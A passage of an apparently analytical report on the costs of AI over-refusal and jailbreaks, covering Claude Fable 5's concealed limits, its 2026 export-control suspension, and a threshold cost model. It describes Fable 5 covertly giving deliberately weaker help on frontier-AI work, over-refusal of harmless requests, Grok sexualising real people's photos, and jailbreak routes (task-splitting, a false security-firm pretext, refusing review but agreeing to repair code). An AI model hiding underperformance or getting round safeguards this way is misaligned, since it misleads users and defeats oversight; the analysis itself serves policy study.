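The higher score measures what a customer gets with the fallback on, and the lower score measures what Fable 5 itself will do. A pharmaceutical company choosing a model might care more about the lower score than about the overall index, but there is no evidence of how many buyers looked at the lower score.

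The refusals may have affected the order of the leading models on Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by about one point (22.8% to 23.8%) on the tasks it did alone, and by two points (22.0% to 24.0%) when the results included Opus 4.8's work. Differences this small could easily be noise.

As another part of its safeguards, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions, so Anthropic went without that result.

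### The hidden limits on AI development

When Fable 5 handed a biology or cybersecurity request to a weaker model, users could see that it had done so. They got no notice when it limited its help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 kept answering these requests but was designed to give less effective help. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's reasons in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic said that recent models could speed up their own development and that it did not want to help "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service.

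Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The reaction was still fierce, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Some critics were safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic, and others had worked there.

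A day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible, and that flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson apologized to users, told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

A longer statement, reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), explains why visible safeguards lead to more over-refusal. If users can see when a safeguard triggers, they can reword a request until it no longer does. The safeguard then has to catch many variations of the request, so it also blocks some harmless requests that resemble them. Users can't tell whether a new wording has got past a hidden safeguard, so the developer can make that safeguard narrower. Anthropic had chosen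 hidden limits because it could ship them quickly "with very few false positives".

The hidden limits thus caused little over-refusal but badly damaged trust. A user who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may spend days acting on it, when a visible refusal would have let them go elsewhere. Anyone working on AI also had reason to doubt even the answers that Fable 5 had not weakened. Critics objected to the restriction itself as well as its concealment. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, and Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

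Anthropic's reversal suggests the company expected the loss of trust to be worse than the extra false positives. Nobody has measured that loss, either with surveys or in money.

### Do users leave after a refusal?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched public logs of real conversations for cases where a model refused one user but answered another who had sent almost the same prompt. This can happen by chance, because models write with some randomness. Kireyev then compared how often the two groups of users sent another message after the first reply. Comparing all users who met refusals with all users who did not would exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations anyway.

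The logs covered 15 models, some of them in two collections of conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal had a clear effect, lowering the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For one open model, Koala-13B, the simple comparison gave a drop of 21 points, which shrank to 3 after the adjustment.

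Users who keep sending messages after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied. Users were, if anything, more likely to continue after GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request, though the estimate is very uncertain. Kireyev found that 78% of their follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. The logs also include refusals of harmful requests, so the results are not specific to over-refusal. Most of the users were enthusiasts and testers on free research platforms, so they had no subscription to cancel.

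Users also dislike refusals when they can compare answers. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two responses from anonymous models. Stefan Pasch analysed about 50,000 of these votes in 2025. According to Kireyev's summary, models won 36% of the time normally and 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of question that models refuse. Voting against a model also takes much less effort than changing supplier, so a lower win rate may not mean a similar loss of customers.

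An experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (confident but false answers). This gives developers an incentive to prefer false answers to refusals, even though a false answer can do more harm than none. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised the average satisfaction rating from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals did not significantly change users' satisfaction with the other answers.

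The way a model declines also affects how users judge it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked people to rate different kinds of response to the same sorts of request. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, and the user's intent explained almost none. A developer may be able to annoy users less by changing how its model declines, without making it comply with more requests.

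Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot by Li and colleagues to connect one bad exchange with a lost customer. About 45% of the users who abandoned the chatbot for good did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% did so after three or fewer. These figures describe only the people who left. To judge how often a failure loses a customer, we would need to know how many users met the same failures and stayed.

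### Support costs and lost sales

Anthropic's public documents show some of the work that false positives create. Before the August update, staff spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. The company has not said what this cost. Its published count of appeals covers account bans, so it leaves out users whose requests fell back to another model.

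Billing is a more direct cost. At launch, Anthropic still billed customers for requests that Fable 5 handed to Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. By September, according to its support pages, Anthropic charged for requests blocked before any output only in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where false positives were rarest. In other categories, it charges nothing for these blocked requests, though it still has to run the classifiers. It has not published how much revenue it gives up this way.

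Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 is a natural place to look for lost sales, because a company has to tell investors what might hurt its business. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Nolan reports a warning that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. The dispute is over contract terms, not classifiers that block harmless questions.

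Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the launch (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Without further evidence, we can't attribute this to refusals, because the company had been growing extremely fast and the government's suspension of Fable 5 had also disrupted its customers' work.

No public data link over-refusal to lost revenue at any developer. A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning customers different refusal thresholds and comparing their later spending, but it would have to answer some requests it considers too risky. Anthropic could make a rougher estimate from its existing records by checking whether spending rose more after the August update among customers who often ask about biology than among similar customers who rarely do.

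## What does a successful jailbreak cost a developer?

When someone gets past a model's safeguards, the developer has to investigate and repair the failure. It may also face bad publicity, lost contracts, lawsuits or government restrictions. If the person goes on to attack someone, the victims suffer the damage. A jailbreak that does more harm to victims doesn't always do more harm to the developer. Two sets of attacks in 2025 harmed organisations but did Anthropic little harm that outsiders can see. In June 2026, the company's best public model was off the market for nearly three weeks because of a jailbreak with no known victims.

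### Who paid for known attacks

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and in some cases demanded more than $500,000.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group jailbroke the model by splitting the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them.

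Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted the authorities and improved its detection. That took staff time, and the reports led to some awkward headlines. The victims had to find out what the intruders had taken, repair their systems and, in the extortion case, decide whether to pay. Neither report includes a total for these losses. Some of the damage might have happened without Claude, since criminals were extorting companies long before chatbots existed. Developers also report only the attacks they detect, so the most skilful attackers may be missing from the record.

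In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that attackers have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and warns that misuse in biology could do even more harm. Nolan reports that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that the insurers and the company could not pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document contains little about risks to people other than investors.

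### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, attack its safeguards for thousands of hours, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. The company had also told the US government several times about the planned 9 June release, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

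Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and stressed that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models were a concern too. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

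On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Accounts of that day conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

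At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic offered only to selected cyber defenders. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

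Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter, because it privately informs a company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of such a letter on AI models as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had often used them to stop chip sales to particular buyers, but never to bar every foreign national from a product, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

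Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the experiment. The researchers gave the models some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

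Moussouris considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, whose work is finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes. She argues that any safeguard that removed the ability would also make the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic's own argument was about uplift, meaning how much the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't already do with other models. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the report, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested could write such code too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

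Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and the Amazon researchers and the government had the evidence to check the result. The comparison shows that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, though what they could get elsewhere may still have been dangerous. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune about a demonstration that used a weaker Claude model to attack a computer with ransomware.

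The exploit is also harder to dismiss than the rest of the report. Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws in its statement of 12 June, and included the exploit in its account of 30 June. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block exploit development, so the safeguards failed here even if the exploit was of no practical help to an attacker.

The main disagreement was over how much a minor jailbreak reveals about the chance of a major one. CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. If one bypass suggests that people will soon find worse ones, it makes sense to act before they do. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argues that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, it could pose the kind of risks that would prompt governments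 to intervene with other technologies.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had reached the safety margin but not the dangerous requests beyond it. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That supports Anthropic's view, although the model had been public for less than four days before the suspension.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials later offered several explanations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Neither explanation is a response to Anthropic's argument. The agency could have confirmed that the technique worked without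 finding that it gave attackers anything new.

Another explanation for the export limits is unrelated to the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in its discussions about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion drove the decision, the suspension was partly a penalty for poor control over customers, and better classifiers would not have prevented it.

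Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments had not reviewed the order and that Kessler said they did not need to. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the centre changed its mind or officials were worried about something else.

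Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models when he lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that goods end up with the wrong users. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, mention a fear that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse advanced AI. In return for access, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW.

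### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the kind of damage Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic has not published the size of the increase. If the company was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the repair made the public hardly any safer, and its main benefit was that Anthropic could sell the model again.

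The company also promised to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Before the launch, it had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams.

Keeping customers' data for 30 days is another recurring expense, because it can lose a developer business even in months when nobody finds a jailbreak. Anthropic said that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz lists it among the possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

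### A large penalty for little measured harm

The suspension's effect on sales is hard to separate from everything else that happened to Anthropic that summer, but FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated its effect on the company's planned stock market listing. After the order, the forecast chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. The central estimate of the company's value stayed near $1.1 trillion. The pessimistic estimate, set so that there was a 10% chance of the value being lower, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls.

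These are one forecaster's judgements, and Anthropic went public in November, earlier than the forecaster expected. The remaining damage comes from investors learning that the government can switch off the company's main product in an afternoon. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

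The penalty bore little relation to the harm. Anthropic kept selling its models throughout the extortion and spying cases of 2025, which had real victims, but the government shut down Fable 5 for every customer over a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found without harming anyone. The penalty seems to have depended more on who found the jailbreak, whom they told and how well the company got on with the administration, though Sacks denied that earlier disputes played any part.

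Customers had little reason to punish Anthropic for this jailbreak, because they had been complaining that Fable 5 refused too much and the technique got it to do useful work. If Anthropic had answered only to its customers, it would probably have loosened the safeguards that June. But the government pushed it the other way within a day.

A developer that fears another such order will want to prevent any jailbreak that would look bad in a demonstration, whether or not it is dangerous. The quickest way is to block more borderline requests, as Anthropic did. Developers may also delay releases. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. Or developers may show their models to officials up to 30 days before release, as the executive order of 2 June invites them to do. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal"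 if they don't.

The order may also discourage developers from being candid about their models' dangers, since a company that said less might have attracted less attention. Anthropic had told the public that models of this class were dangerous without safeguards, which made any bypass sound alarming. Moussouris pointed out that other American models had fewer guardrails and almost the same abilities, yet the order did not cover them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

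A penalty that grew with the danger would give developers a reason to concentrate on the worst jailbreaks. Officials would first need an agreed way to judge severity. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the government set up a regular process to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess them and match the response to the risk. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

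### What developers pay for jailbreaks

Developers also pay for jailbreaks through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting a weakness privately so that the developer can fix it before an attacker finds it. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public test of its classifiers with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test, so Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of attempts. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic started a programme to collect cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting weaknesses.

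These prices reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find and how many people enjoy looking for one, but they are a very poor guide to the damage it could do. A criminal who can demand $500,000 from a single victim has no financial reason to hand over a working method for $25,000. Bounties work because most people who are good at jailbreaking would never extort a hospital, and because a small payment may persuade them to write up what they found.

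After June 2026, even a much larger bounty would seem small compared with the cost of a suspension. But a bounty only gets a developer early notice. Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about their finding, but the government heard about it before Anthropic had a fix.

### Legal liability for misuse

Liability law could make developers pay for some of the harm to victims. In the United States, someone injured by an attack would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The developer can answer that the attacker chose to commit a crime and that other tools would have worked just as well. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June would also help in court, because a victim will struggle to prove that Fable 5 made the difference if eight other models can write the same exploit.

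Developers can also blame the user for getting around the safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product and that its terms forbid users to bypass its protections. This defense is weaker when the victim is a third party who never agreed to the terms, as in most cyberattacks. It is also harder to make for a company that has said publicly that it expects people to jailbreak its models, because courts are more willing to hold a business responsible for misuse it could foresee.

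New laws fill only part of this gap. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and none of it goes to victims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving negligence, but a business hit by ransomware can't use them.

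Even under strict liability, a company can't pay out more than it owns. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. That would cover the losses from almost any cyberattack to date, but it could fall far short of those from a pandemic.

### Grok's image tools

Regulators can also act when nobody has jailbroken a model. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok did so without needing to be tricked, and often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

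Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The UK regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue under British law and 6% under EU law. X first limited the image tools to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

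A jailbreak defeats a limit the developer has set, but xAI had set hardly any on these requests. The harm was also easy to see, because the women in the pictures could identify themselves and complain, and regulators could compare the images with existing laws. Ofcom and the Commission opened formal cases under published rules and gave the company a chance to respond, while Anthropic received a letter without details and had a few hours.

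The fixes also differed. Few people have a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph, so xAI could block those requests without affecting many honest users. Anthropic had to block a way of asking for coding help that its customers use every day.

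## What jailbreak rate would a profit-seeking developer choose?

A developer loses a little each time its safeguards refuse a harmless request, and usually more each time a jailbreak succeeds. If it cared only about profit, it would set its classifier to minimise the sum of these losses. Economists have long used the same reasoning to study accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes, and so minimises the cost of taking care plus the expected harm. For AI safeguards, much of the cost of care comes from refusing harmless requests.

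### The cost model

The developer's total cost is

C = H × F × c + A × M × d

where H is the number of harmless requests, F the false-positive rate and c the developer's cost for each harmless request refused. A is the number of attacks, M the miss rate and d the developer's cost for each attack that succeeds.

A stricter threshold raises F and lowers M. The developer gains from tightening the threshold as long as the jailbreaks this prevents would have cost more than the extra refusals. It should stop when the two are equal:

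H × c × (small increase in F) = A × d × (resulting decrease in M)

At that point, the developer refuses d ÷ c more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. If a successful attack costs the developer $100 and a refusal costs it one cent, it should tighten its threshold until it refuses 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional attack stopped. In the earlier example with 100 million requests, the stricter threshold blocked about 40,000 more harmless requests for each additional attack stopped. A developer with these costs would reject that change, but would accept it if a successful attack cost more than $400.

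To find the best setting, we need to know how the two errors are related. A simple curve is

M = k ÷ F

where a smaller k means a better classifier. On this curve, halving the misses doubles the false positives. The total cost becomes HcF + Adk/F, and setting its derivative to zero gives

F = √(kAd ÷ Hc) and M = √(kHc ÷ Ad)

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a developer receives 100 million harmless requests and loses $0.01 for each one it refuses. It also faces 10,000 attacks and loses $100 for each one that succeeds. If k = 0.0001, the best setting refuses 1% of the harmless requests (1 million) and lets through 1% of the attacks (100). Each kind of error then costs the developer $10,000.

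Halving the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the cost of refusals by $5,000 but raise the cost of successful attacks by $10,000. Doubling it to 2% would raise the cost of refusals by $10,000 and reduce the cost of successful attacks by only $5,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | False positives | Misses | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 1% | 100 |
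| Each success costs $10,000, the full cost to society | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Competition makes each refusal four times as costly | 0.5% | 2% | 200 |
| A fallback makes each refusal a quarter as costly | 2% | 0.5% | 50 |
| A better classifier lowers k to 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |

Because the formulas contain square roots, multiplying the cost of a successful jailbreak by 100 cuts the miss rate only tenfold. The better classifier achieves the same reduction while refusing a hundredth as many harmless requests, so classifier research can be worth far more than changing the threshold.

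A developer can also do the calculation separately for each subject. Suppose 1 million of the harmless requests and 100 of the attacks are about biology, and a successful biology attack would cost the developer $1 million on average. With the original curve, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 100%. Blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology when it launched Fable 5, can therefore be the profitable choice if the classifier is still crude and the developer expects a successful attack to be expensive enough.

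The model leaves out several effects that would change the numbers. A customer may put up with one refusal but leave after the tenth, so the cost per refusal can rise with the refusal rate. Attackers are likely to choose the AI model that is easiest to jailbreak, so A would grow as M did. And one success with a universal jailbreak can lead to thousands more. The developer should still compare the last extra refusals with the jailbreaks they prevent, but it would have to include these effects in the comparison.

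### Why the developer's choice is usually too loose

In the original example, the developer bears $100 of the $10,000 that a successful attack costs society. The rest is an external cost, which falls on people such as hospital patients whose records an attacker has stolen. At the developer's preferred setting, refusals and successful attacks together cost society $1.01 million. At a stricter setting, with 10% false positives, they would cost $200,000. But the stricter setting would raise the developer's own cost from $20,000 to $101,000, so the developer has no financial reason to switch.

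Refusals have external costs as well. A biologist who loses a day's work because of a refusal may lose much more than the developer does. If the full cost of a refusal is four cents, of which the developer bears one, the best setting for society is 5% false positives and 0.2% misses. In general, on this curve,

developer's F ÷ society's best F = √(developer's share of jailbreak costs ÷ its share of refusal costs)

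A profit-seeking developer will allow too many jailbreaks only if it bears a smaller share of the harm from jailbreaks than of the harm from refusals. This is likely, because refusals affect its customers, while most victims of jailbreaks are strangers. Shavell compares a water heater that bursts in a customer's home with a company truck that damages someone else's car. Customers who know how risky each firm's heaters are will pay less for riskier ones, so firms have a reason to make safe heaters even without liability. The car's owner has no such influence over the truck company.

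Even customers have little influence if they can't tell which firm is safer. In Shavell's model, firms then take no care unless the law makes them liable, because a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one. A bank worried about attacks on itself might pay extra for a model that resists jailbreaks, but published attack success rates are so hard to compare that the bank may not know which model to buy.

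Rare disasters make the problem worse. An average cost of $10,000 per successful jailbreak could mean that one in 10 million causes $100 billion of harm and the rest cause none. If the example's 100 successes occur over a year, the developer would wait an average of 100,000 years for the disaster. Its own records would almost certainly contain no harmful jailbreaks. It could use a forecast instead, but a manager facing weekly customer complaints may find it easy to doubt a forecast of something that has never happened.

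A disaster can also cost more than the company owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident that costs $100,000 as one that costs $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

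Suppose in this example that one success in 100 million causes $1 trillion of harm, which again averages $10,000 per success, and that the developer is legally liable for all of it. If the developer can lose at most $100 billion, it counts only $1,000 per success. It therefore chooses about 3.2% false positives and 0.32% misses, which lets through 32 attacks instead of the 10 that would be best for society.

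How much a developer's limited assets weaken its incentive to be careful depends on the size of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount that insurers could mostly or fully cover. Anthropic could pay that several times over, so its limited assets give it little reason to be careless about a loss of this size. A small developer might be unable to pay even 1% of it.

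### When reputation, liability or regulation can correct it

The risk to its reputation gives a developer a reason to prevent jailbreaks if customers hear about an attack, learn which model the attacker used and care enough to leave. That reason is strongest when the victims are customers themselves.

Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, can work even if the victims are strangers. A developer that had to pay $10,000 for every successful jailbreak would choose a false positive rate of 10% out of self-interest, and no regulator would need to know the shape of its trade-off curve. But if victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay $1,000 per successful jailbreak and would choose a rate of 3.2%, as it would if it had too little money to pay in full.

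Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell shows that this gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because meeting the standard frees them from liability. In the trillion-dollar example, suppose the court requires a false-positive rate of 10%. A developer with $300 billion to lose would comply, although under strict liability it would choose a rate of only 5.5%. A developer with $100 billion to lose would not comply, because that would cost it about $100,000 in refusals, while refusing less and risking a lawsuit would cost about $63,000.

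A negligence rule has two drawbacks. Courts have to decide how much care is right, which would be difficult for a classifier threshold. And a firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs, so its price is too low and it sells too much of a dangerous product. An AI developer that meets the standard might sell a capable model to everyone when selling only to selected customers would be better.

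Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits and direct rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their classifiers than regulators do, which favours lawsuits. But a catastrophe could cost more than developers own, and victims may not be able to trace an attack to a particular model. For the worst misuse, these two problems make a strong case for direct rules, if regulators can test safeguards well enough to enforce the rules.

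Compulsory insurance could partly solve the problem of limited assets. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes modeling AI liability on the system for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against that liability. Few would buy that much insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example, that part would be seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover.

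Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the developer has less reason to prevent a loss that the insurer will pay for. For jailbreaks, an insurer would need its own tests of the safeguards, and those tests would have to predict attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Some losses are too large for any insurer to cover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones, so that developers bear some of the cost before a disaster happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would be legally novel and would give developers too little information about which risks to reduce. It argues instead for a government insurer that charges each developer according to its risk, but notes that governments couldn't pay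 for an existential catastrophe either.

American lawmakers considered both approaches in autumn 2026. Senators debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A bipartisan group of senators also called for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In the House, Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In the cost model, the liability proposals would raise d, and the proof requirement could limit M directly if officials counted a low enough miss rate among the reasonable steps.

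### When a penalty makes the developer too strict

The law can also push a developer past the best setting for society. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, study firms that don't know exactly where a court will draw the line. Let x be the amount of risk a firm takes, L(x) the expected harm to others, and P(x) the chance that a court will hold it liable for all of that harm. At the socially best level of risk, the firm's gain from taking slightly more is

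(1 − P) × L′ − P′ × L

where L′ and P′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The firm may escape liability, which encourages it to take more risk. But more risk also raises its chance of having to pay for the whole harm, which encourages caution. If the second term is larger, the firm is too careful. A railway company, for example, might spend too much on stopping sparks from its engines because a court could otherwise blame it for every fire in the neighbouring fields.

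Firms are tempted to be too careful because narrowly missing the standard brings a large penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that this temptation disappears if a firm pays only for the harm beyond what it would have caused by meeting the standard. The all-or-nothing suspension of Fable 5 was very different from such a rule.

Suppose, in the original example, that a government order would cost the developer $1 billion and that the chance of an order equals the miss rate. The developer's best setting is then about 32% false positives and 0.03% misses, which is three times as many false positives as would be best for society. A penalty of $99 million would have led the developer to choose exactly 10%, the best rate for society. An arbitrary penalty can therefore correct a setting that is too loose only by luck.

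The result also depends on whether stricter safeguards make an order less likely. If skilled researchers will always find some jailbreak that alarms officials, the expected penalty is the same at every threshold, and the developer has no reason to refuse more requests.

### Can competition make models safer?

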